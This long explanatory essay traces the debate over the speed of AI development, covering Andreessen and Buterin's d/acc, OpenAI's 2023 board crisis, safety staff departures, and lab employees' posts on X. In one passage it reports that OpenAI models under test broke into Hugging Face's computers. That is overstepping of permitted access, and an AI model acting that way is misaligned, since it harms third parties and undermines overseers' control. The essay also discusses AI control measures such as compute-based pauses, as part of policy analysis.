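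Suppose a lab worth $50 billion can release a model early. The model would bring $100 billion in benefits, of which the lab would keep $2 billion, but there is a 1% chance that criminals would use it to do $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the public should refuse. The lab still has a financial reason to go ahead, because the most it can lose is its own $50 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $0.5 billion, which leaves an expected profit of about $1.5 billion. A law that required the lab to insure against the full damage would leave every other decision to the market.

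Buterin draws the same lesson from environmental history. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after people worried about the climate spent decades researching and paying for them. In his view, the "techno-capital machine" would not have achieved either by itself. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) compares the problem with carbon emissions, where a carbon price makes polluters account for the damage they do to others.

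Andreessen answers that stagnant planned economies pollute more, citing the Aral Sea, which Soviet irrigation drained. This is a good point. He adds that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago, which is true but irrelevant, because there are now three times as many Americans and warming depends on total emissions.

His own examples also involved a good deal of planning. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, vaccines and the internet, but governments or foundations paid for much of the early work on all three. He praises President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear power stations by 2000, a case of central planning. He writes that markets prevent monopolies, but Buterin found otherwise at Ethereum. The computers that run Ethereum can use any of several programs, and a bug in a dominant one could bring the network down. One program, Prysm, once ran on more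 than 70% of the machines, and its share fell below 45% only after Ethereum's developers campaigned for people to switch.

Nuclear power is still his best evidence against caution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mostly by replacing coal. People probably died each time public fear stopped a safe reactor, and nobody mourned them as victims of regulation. Defenders of AI rules should take that history seriously. But by the 1980s engineers could estimate the harm from the worst possible reactor accident, and nobody can yet do that for superintelligence.

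### Is delay a form of murder?

Andreessen was writing about AI that somebody had prevented from existing, which is a stronger case for calling it murder than a simple failure to invent something. A chemist who retires early kills nobody, even if another year's work would have produced a new antibiotic. But if a man holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, most people would blame him for the death, and some would call it killing. A regulator who delays a working vaccine looks a little like that man. Buterin agrees with the accelerationists here. He thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too slow, and that bioethicists treat twenty deaths in a failed trial as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic.

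People who want to slow AI differ from the man on the beach because they think the rescue itself may kill other people. They are more like a police officer who stops an ambulance at a bridge that engineers say may collapse. The patient may die, and the engineers may be wrong. Whether the officer was right depends on how likely the collapse was and how many people were on the bridge, and calling the delay "murder" ignores both. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. If Andreessen counts statistical deaths from delay, he also has to count those from haste. That comparison requires numbers, which economists and philosophers began to supply in the following years.

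Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" is also too broad. The signers of the March letter wanted to pause only models stronger than GPT-4, and they wrote that they did not mean AI development in general, so a hospital could have kept training a program to read X-rays. Fortune's writer doubted that anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in medicine, and a critic at 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. He could reply that general models may become the best medical researchers, so pausing them would also delay cures. That is plausible, but the number of deaths caused by a six-month pause would then depend on what the next models would have cured six months sooner.

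Taken literally, the principle applies to too many people. a16z has put billions of dollars into cryptocurrency that could have gone into medical AI, and nobody thinks that makes its partners murderers. Andreessen could drop the word "murder" and say that delaying a life-saving technology is a serious wrong unless the danger averted is larger. Most of his opponents would agree, and the dispute would then be about the size of the danger.

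### The investor's interest

Andreessen's firm, a16z, owned shares in AI companies, including OpenAI. He was open about this, and ended the June essay by promising to back as many AI builders as the firm could. He also offered a useful way to think about such interests, which economists take from Prohibition in 1920s America. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while "bootleggers" made money selling it illegally, and the same law suited both. Andreessen cast alarmed researchers as the Baptists and the chief executives of large labs, who would gain from rules that small rivals could not afford to follow, as the bootleggers. He added that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to stoke fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too. By that test, an investor who would lose money if governments regulated AI is probably also a bootlegger.

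A financial interest like this matters when readers must take a person's word or cannot see what the person has left out. Andreessen had good reason to know Nordhaus's 2% figure and little reason to look for estimates of damage to bystanders. Venture fund managers also typically keep about a fifth of the fund's profits and bear little of its losses, so a gamble can look better to them than to the public.

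An investor's financial interest doesn't matter when readers can check a claim for themselves. Solow's estimate and the record of nuclear power are the same no matter who cites them. Whoever makes the argument about murder, its strength depends on the examples of the bridge and the lifeguard. Andreessen wrote in June that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and that he would consider the arguments on their merits, but he soon called concern about AI risk a cult.

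### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Buterin published his reply on 27 November 2023. He shared much of Andreessen's optimism and said he was very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down. But he disagreed with him about AI, which he regarded as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, and so not closely comparable to the telephone or the printing press. He argued that a superintelligent system could come into conflict with people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%.

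He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It calls for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves ahead of those that help attackers. Researchers in effective altruism had already proposed something similar, called "differential technology development", to which Buterin added a strong distrust of central power. If software is hard to break into, governments have less reason to spy on everyone in search of hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to order people to stay at home. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so helped it survive with a weak central government.

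Engineered viruses show why it matters whether defences arrive before threats. Buterin noted that someone could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the material within five days. He favours defences such as far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and, on the evidence so far, does little harm to people.

Suppose terrorists infect 100 people with a new virus, and each infected person passes it to three others within five days. Suppose also that lamps and air filters in public buildings would cut transmission by 70%, so that each person infects 0.9 others on average. If the lamps and filters are already installed, the outbreak shrinks with every round and ends after about 1,000 infections. If they are not, almost nine million people have caught the virus after ten rounds, or fifty days, and a country cannot refit its buildings in that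 time.

An accelerationist could argue from this example that speeding up everything equally helps, but AI is unlikely to do that. If the tools for designing such a virus become cheap in four years and the lamps become widespread in eight, there are four dangerous years. If everything goes twice as fast, those dates become two and four, and only two dangerous years remain. But software can help design a virus, while people still have to manufacture, approve and install millions of lamps. If AI brings the virus forward to year two and the lamps still take eight years, the danger lasts six years. Buterin would also spend money and effort on bringing the lamps forward. If they were widespread by year two, there would be no gap.

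Buterin's approach has limits, some of which he admits. Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, since a model that designs vaccines contains a lot of information about viruses. Defensive technologies also protect people who did not pay for them, so companies will sell too few unless someone subsidises them. His examples of success include smog and the ozone hole, which people noticed and then repaired over decades. Repairing damage afterwards works only if people survive the first disaster. Buterin had no defensive technology to offer against superintelligence in 2023. He hoped that people would gradually merge with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces, and so keep some control.

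By January 2025 Buterin, a self-described techno-optimist, was prepared to consider slowing AI. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated his philosophy a year on and made two proposals for AI safety, which ChainCatcher (2025) summarises. The first would make AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. The second was a "soft pause", a control on industrial computing hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% in an emergency. His most developed version would let large AI machines run only while three international bodies renewed their permission every week, for all the machines at once, so that no body could favour its own side. While it lasted, this would be a far harsher measure than the one sought by the signers of the 2023 letter.

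In late 2026, Buterin sounded less hopeful about slowing AI. Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reported in November that he considered it a lost cause and feared that safety would come to mean the supremacy of a few. Soon afterwards he wrote an essay against what the blogger Scott Alexander had called Plan C, in which safety-minded labs gain a lead over developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that the plan could make even the safety-minded labs distrust one another. He still favoured international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), but wanted it alongside wider access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

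Buterin has long disliked the idea of a single leader in AI. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see one body control advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years, and a majority chose the delay every time. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are a self-selected group, but the size of the margins surprised him. Open-weight models do spread power, and they help defenders who could not otherwise afford good tools. But someone designing a virus can use them too, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Buterin's own reasoning about defence would favour holding back the most dangerous open-weight models until protections against such viruses are in place.

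## 2023 to 2025: Sam Altman's dismissal and later disputes over speed inside the labs

On Friday 17 November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave that day was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples.

Four directors decided to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. They could do so because OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its business. All of them except Sutskever were independent and held no shares. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost his post as the board's chairman and resigned.

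### Five days in November

Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, immediately began planning Altman's reinstatement, according to Fortune (2023). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting at which senior managers told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The managers included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. When the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission.

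Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, which he opposed. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who had publicly said that AI development should go much more slowly. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

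On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter telling the directors to resign and bring Altman back. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The count is probably about right, since OpenAI's next chairman also put support for Altman above 95%. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the week before, also signed.

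Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat. In 2026 a jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman had discussed new directors, according to Courthouse News.

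### The accelerationist reading

Many accelerationists treated the affair as a battle against "doomers", their mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after the dismissal. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) also quotes Beff Jezos, who accused effective altruists of infiltrating the company and advised founders to choose an "e/acc-friendly" board. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". After Altman's return, The Free Press declared that "the e/accs are in control".

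They had some grounds for this. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and the board had picked a chief executive who wanted to slow down. Altman and Toner had also quarrelled over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and linked the release of ChatGPT to hurried corner-cutting elsewhere. Altman berated her for criticising her own company, according to Fortune (2024), and then tried to get her off the board.

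But the people who knew the directors' reasons denied that speed was one of them. Shear wrote that the decision had nothing to do with a specific disagreement on safety. Toner wrote after leaving that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

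The new directors commissioned that inquiry and published only a summary, so it is weak evidence on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed. It is better evidence that speed was not the reason, because Toner and the company agreed on this while disagreeing about much else. Toner might have denied that speed was the reason to play down her connection with effective altruism. But if the board had dismissed Altman for moving too fast, she could have openly defended the decision as part of a nonprofit board's job.

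Witnesses gave more detail in spring 2026, when a jury in Oakland, California, heard Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", a description Altman rejected. Sutskever had also said under oath that he took much of his evidence from Murati without checking it with the others involved, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

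The individual complaints vary in strength. Toner said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the underlying model had been available to developers for eight months, and that few people at OpenAI expected much interest in the chatbot. However, the former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

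A complaint that matters more for safety came from Murati. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. If that is true, he failed on both candour and safety, since directors cannot judge whether safety checks work if the chief executive misreports them. Directors with no fear of AI might also have dismissed him for it. Those who feared a catastrophe had more reason to object, so their beliefs may have made the complaint seem more serious without being the reason for the decision.

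The popular reading is therefore wrong about the motive but partly right about the result. Investors got the chief executive they wanted, and two directors who had worried about AI risk were gone. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at the company, testified that the new board lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Microsoft's job offer settled the dispute, and neither side won by persuading the other that AI should go faster. Toner's remark about the mission makes sense only if closing OpenAI would have slowed its work or made it safer. With Microsoft ready to hire everyone, the same researchers could have continued their work at a company with no nonprofit in charge.

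### Why 747 people signed

Some signers were loyal to Altman, who had hired many of them and led the company through its success with ChatGPT. Others had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Some feared for the company, and some believed in developing AI quickly and thought Altman would do it. A person could have all four motives, and once most employees had signed, those who hadn't were conspicuous.

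The clearest evidence of why people signed is that some feared the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep it from being destroyed. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Campbell backed his return only because she thought it was the best way to stop the company disintegrating, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. These three were unusually critical of Altman and may not be typical of the other signers, but their cases show that people could sign without sharing his approach to speed.

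The Free Press quoted an anonymous source who said that almost all of the staff who threatened to quit had an e/acc mindset. The signatures cannot support this, because people could sign the letter without revealing a view on speed. It offered no choice between a fast chief executive and a slow one who could also hold the company together. The total of 747 signatures from 770 employees could have included 77 accelerationists or 400, which would be 10% or 54% of the signers.

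### The departures of 2024

The staff's unity behind Altman lasted about six months. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, set up in July 2023 to find, within four years, a way to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI broke up the team that week and moved its remaining members into other groups. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasted the turmoil with the previous November, when hundreds of employees had stood behind Altman.

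Leike and Sutskever left for different reasons. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic to continue the same work. Sutskever later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Leike's departure is good evidence of a dispute over priorities, while Sutskever's is much weaker evidence of one.

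OpenAI's treatment of departing staff made such disputes hard for outsiders to judge. In the same week, Vox revealed that people leaving the company had to sign a promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares, and the company dropped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, had refused to sign, which could have cost him about $1.7 million. Few employees would have done the same, so the low number of public complaints before May 2024 is poor evidence that staff were content.

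On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture open to criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

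OpenAI had already announced an anonymous hotline in March, but the signers also wanted a route to people outside the company. They did not ask any lab to slow down. Someone who wanted faster AI development could have signed, since hidden faults can cause accidents that lead to stricter rules. In August two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to ask Altman how OpenAI treated whistleblowers, citing repeated warnings from employees and directors that it had sacrificed safety for profit.

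In October Miles Brundage, who led a team on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI, also left. He said the company was disbanding the team and moving its members to others. This can be a sensible way to organise safety work, because researchers inside a product group hear about decisions earlier and can influence them. But they also answer to a manager with a release date, and there may be no product group responsible for questions about AI ten years from now. Campbell, who was on the team, could not find a place to do the work she cared about, and she left too.

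### Rivals criticise xAI

The accusations spread between companies in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, then one of the strongest models in the world, without publishing a report on its safety tests. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, after xAI changed its instructions. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own but did at least some testing before release and published the results.

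Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report. It was harder to tell whether xAI had run the tests. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a short report in August, when millions of people could already use the model. One of the main reasons to publish such tests is to let outsiders find flaws in them before release, and the late report made that impossible.

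xAI's rivals were not always punctual either. Earlier that year Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Barak and Marks were defending an industry habit that nobody enforced. Each company that ignored the habit made it more costly for the others to keep.

The episode also fits poorly with how Musk described himself. He presented himself to the jury in 2026 as a leading advocate of AI safety and argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But xAI was also a business, and Campbell, although a witness for his side, said its approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

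### How safety and product staff share a company

Accelerationists and people who fear catastrophe usually work together without conflict, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The method began as alignment research, and it helped turn a program that merely continued text into ChatGPT. The two groups come into conflict when a safety measure delays a release or uses resources that could go into a stronger model.

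Under the rules OpenAI adopted in December 2023, a group of safety staff reviewed the risks of a new model and made recommendations, but the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. In 2024 the board also gave a safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay releases. That is a real check, but a committee that meets a few times around a launch sees only what staff bring to it. Most of the choices that determine how safe a model is, such as which data to use and which tests to run, come months earlier.

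A fixed launch date can also cut testing short without anyone deciding to do so. If a company plans four weeks of training and then four weeks of tests, and the training runs two weeks late, the testers lose half their time. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

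Computing power causes a more lasting conflict, because a chip that a safety researcher is using is unavailable to anyone else for training models or serving customers. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would fall to 2% if the company's total grew tenfold, even if managers kept the promise in full. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She replied that this was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

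Her answer is right if the mission is mainly to study risks and advise the world. It is less convincing if safety researchers need to examine the strongest models, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed, because somebody has to pay for those models. But the need for money justifies only enough commercial work to fund the research, and it doesn't justify letting the research budget shrink as revenue grows.

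Owning shares gives employees the same incentive. A researcher who owns $2 million of stock and recommends a delay that would lower the company's value by 5% stands to lose $100,000. If the delay prevents a disaster, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, though owning shares does give employees a reason to avoid a scandal that would hurt the company. Employees can still act against this incentive. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case. One of them, whom Fortune (2025) identified as Markov, said a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

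People who lose these arguments can leave, as Leike did and as others would in 2026. Resigning may help them do better work elsewhere, and a safety researcher's resignation can alert the public, but the company then has fewer people who will object to the next rushed launch. The researchers who stay have more influence on the models, but they usually have to persuade, in private, the colleagues who control the launch date and the chips.

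## 2023 to 2026: how AI lab employees write about acceleration online

Lab employees also argue publicly about how fast AI should be developed, mostly on X (Twitter until July 2023). AI researchers had long used Twitter to announce papers and criticize other people's, so lab staff, investors, journalists and critics were already reading the same posts when ChatGPT came out. Junior engineers can reply to chief executives there and sometimes get an answer. Some employees post under their own names, and others use pseudonyms, though many of their colleagues know who is behind them.

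Effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew up online. In *The Automation Race*, the columnist Kevin Roose recalls bored technology workers meeting late at night in group chats and Twitter Spaces (live audio rooms) to talk philosophy and complain about the gloom surrounding AI. Within a few months, Marc Andreessen was joining them.

### An OpenAI employee called roon

The best-known pseudonymous account at a frontier lab belongs to an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon". He built a following in early 2022 by popularising a joke that divides people into "shape rotators", who are good at maths and spatial puzzles, and "wordcels", who are good only with words. His posts, mostly in lower case, mix serious arguments about AI with aphorisms and mockery. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls him an "extremely-unofficial company representative".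 This probably suits both sides, because OpenAI has a popular voice it can disown, and roon's jokes get more attention from readers who suspect he has seen the next model.

In February 2024 roon, an OpenAI employee, told his followers that "pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve AGI", and that worrying about when it would arrive was idle anxiety over something they could not control. That is sensible advice for people who don't work in AI, but it is odder coming from OpenAI, where staff had shown three months earlier that they could help decide who ran the company.

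Roon sounded different in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Alexander thought he seemed "spooked". Roon still doubted that one company should slow down by itself, but he thought people had been right in 2023 to argue for saving any pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would achieve a lot. Guillaume Verdon's e/acc movement opposes a pause at any stage, so it would have been a mistake to count roon as e/acc because of his earlier posts.

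### Words and slogans

The simplest way to signal support for acceleration was to add "e/acc" to a name or profile. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés found at least seven sub-labels by late 2023 and quoted a Twitter user who called them "pronouns for tech people". The design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot compared them to naming one's university in a profile. The labels let people feel proud of their work and gave them a common enemy.

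Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and echoes "incel", internet slang for a resentful man who cannot find a sexual partner. "Wordcel" has the same ending, and so does "safetycel", which means someone who puts safety first. The insult is mostly social, since it casts cautious people as timid and a bit pathetic. It also lumps together people who want to ban superintelligence and those who want a few more weeks of testing.

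"Feel the AGI" came from inside OpenAI. According to The Atlantic, Ilya Sutskever led employees in chanting it at their 2022 holiday party, and staff made an emoji of it for their internal chat. The phrase expresses a belief that AGI is close and important, which people on both sides of the argument about speed hold. People who want to go faster use it as a cheer, but when Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 over OpenAI's neglect of safety, he told his former colleagues in a thread on X to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness it deserved.

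A banner with Verdon's slogan, "Accelerate or die", hung in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference nearby. Another sign at the party showed the words "Come and Take It" over a diagram of a neural network. Texan rebels flew those words beneath a picture of a cannon in 1835, and American gun owners have since adopted them. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Verdon's company co-sponsored the event. The musician Grimes was the DJ, but she said she "deeply" disagreed with the movement and wanted to play in "enemy territory", so even attending was poor evidence of belief.

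Lab staff have a habit of hinting at unreleased results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, marked GPT-4's first anniversary in March 2024 with a post that Willison reproduced on his blog. He hoped everyone had enjoyed some time to relax, because it would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time". That August, a few weeks after Reuters reported that "Strawberry" was the code name of a secret OpenAI project, Sam Altman posted a photograph of strawberries in a garden. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September.

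Both hints had some basis, and Aschenbrenner also plainly meant his. Three months later, after OpenAI had dismissed him for an alleged leak, he published a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. But readers could not be sure of his view until he had argued for it at length.

### What the posts are for

One purpose of these posts is recruitment. Verdon told a Twitter Space in 2023 that friends who worked on powerful technologies were getting depressed because people kept telling them they were bad. He wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, was less kind, telling Dodds that e/acc was a "balm for researchers" who earn enormous sums by automating other people's jobs. Both accounts can be true. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, so they benefit from free advertising when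 those researchers' feeds make the work look heroic and fun.

Some followers were entirely earnest. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who had organised an e/acc gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that the role of AI builders emerges directly from "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, used e/acc to mean solving current practical problems, and he worried that AI would eliminate jobs in Pakistan and Indonesia.

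Hints also serve as marketing, and they raise the poster's status, since a hint works only if the poster knows something the reader does not. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi records an exchange from August 2026 in which an OpenAI employee called Tibo listed signs that would show the company had developed really good models, such as sudden gains in efficiency. Altman replied, "it could be faster." About a day later, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics.

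Jokes also let employees try out an opinion. An engineer who writes that the whole company has gone mad can call it a joke if the boss objects, or begin a serious conversation if colleagues agree. Staff who criticise their employer under their own names tend to soften the criticism with praise instead. When OpenAI launched Sora, a social media app filled with AI-generated videos, the researcher John Hallman wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" and admitted to some concern, then praised the team for doing the best job it possibly could. APH Networks' *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* quotes both the concern and the praise. The concern is probably more informative, since praising a colleague's launch carries little risk.

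### What a joke can prove

In 2022 Altman replied to a post by Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, with "you cannot outaccelerate me". Accelerationists enjoyed the reply, and Dodds writes that Altman was "publicly flirting" with Verdon's ideas. Roose treats it as a joke.

Altman may have agreed with e/acc. He may also have been boasting, as the head of a company that was moving faster than its rivals, or just have liked a funny account. Taken literally, he was claiming that he was fast, not that speed is good. He could have written the same words sincerely if he thought OpenAI had to stay ahead because its rivals would be more careless. He had made a similar argument in 2015, when he urged that someone other than Google should reach AGI first.

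Altman's joke is weak evidence that he was a convinced accelerationist, because many kinds of people could have made it and making it required no sacrifice. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought there was a 20% chance that he was one. If an accelerationist in his job had a 30% chance of making the joke, and any other competitive chief executive who liked Twitter had a 20% chance, the reader's estimate should rise to about 27%. If every rival had offered to slow down together under a binding agreement and Altman had refused, that would have been stronger evidence. If an accelerationist were ten times as likely to refuse as anyone else, the estimate would rise from 20% to 71%.

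Ironic posts are also easy to quote selectively. In the summer of 2026 roon wrote that it was false modesty to dismiss the importance of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. When someone answered that he sounded like a religious fanatic, he replied, "I am a religious fanatic, thank you for noticing". Anyone who saw only the reply might take him for a zealot eager for the singularity.

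His original post was gloomier and more serious, and people were less likely to repeat it. He had written that a planet goes through such an event only once, that it was strange to be alive for it, and that this "bodes poorly in some ways". He was sympathetic to the argument that if humanity had a vast future ahead, nearly everyone who ever lived would live in it, so finding ourselves at the turning point suggests that few people may come after us. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, but it gives no reason to welcome the singularity.

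Other jokes are ambiguous. Thezvi also quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who asked people not to be unkind to those who say that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is hitting a wall, because "We all need a little hope in our lives." She was teasing sceptics who keep predicting that progress will stall. But she was also treating a stall as something to hope for, and the joke works only if fast progress is a little frightening.

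### False insiders

In January 2025 several pseudonymous accounts, which may have been run by outsiders, began to write as if they belonged to OpenAI insiders. Thane Ruthenis reconstructed the episode in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The accounts suggested that a newly trained model had surprised and scared its makers. In a viral comment quoted by Fortune (2025), the widely read essayist Gwern Branwen offered the explanation that OpenAI might have "broken out" and be close to models that could automate AI research. When the press reported a real but modest OpenAI project, a model for designing proteins, the accounts changed their story to fit. They then promised superintelligence within weeks.

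Noam Brown, a well-known researcher at OpenAI, then complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Altman also complained that the hype was out of control, though two weeks earlier he had posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side".

The only employee Ruthenis found discussing the rumour under a real name was Brown, who was playing it down. One of the accounts claimed to be blackmailing OpenAI's managers for permission to leak. Ruthenis still leaned slightly towards thinking OpenAI had arranged the affair, partly because an Axios report about coming "PhD-level superagents" appeared at a convenient moment. The evidence for that is thin. Accounts can add details after a news story without inside help, and a company running a secret hype campaign would have had little reason to let its chief executive and a senior researcher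 undercut it. OpenAI may still have contributed, because years of real hints from its staff had taught readers to look for meaning in vague posts.

### Nobody has counted the posts

No published study appears to count lab employees' posts about acceleration or sort their accounts by opinion. The nearest academic work, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), is qualitative. It analyses two long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and traces the ideas in them to online communities, some of whose members call themselves accelerationists or hold similar views. It quotes selected posts and gives no numbers.

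Their best example is "Janus", a pseudonymous user of X who coaxes Claude into strange, mystical conversations. When Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI US, asked publicly what Janus was doing, one person compared Janus to a "spiritual entertainer" and another accused Janus of "engagement farming" (posting for attention). Elmore herself complained of "mystery cult horror" role-play, though she warmed to Janus after they talked. Shanahan, who had been having similar conversations with Claude, suggested that Janus was studying an exotic kind of mind, stretching philosophical concepts, making performance art and having fun, all at once. Janus agreed on every point, so these posts can't be classified as either sincere or joking.

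Even a perfect count of posts would be weak evidence of what a company's staff believe. At a lab with 5,000 employees, 100 might post regularly, and 50 of those 100 might be accelerationists. Accelerationists would then make up 1% of the company if none of the silent employees agreed with them, and 99% if all of them did.

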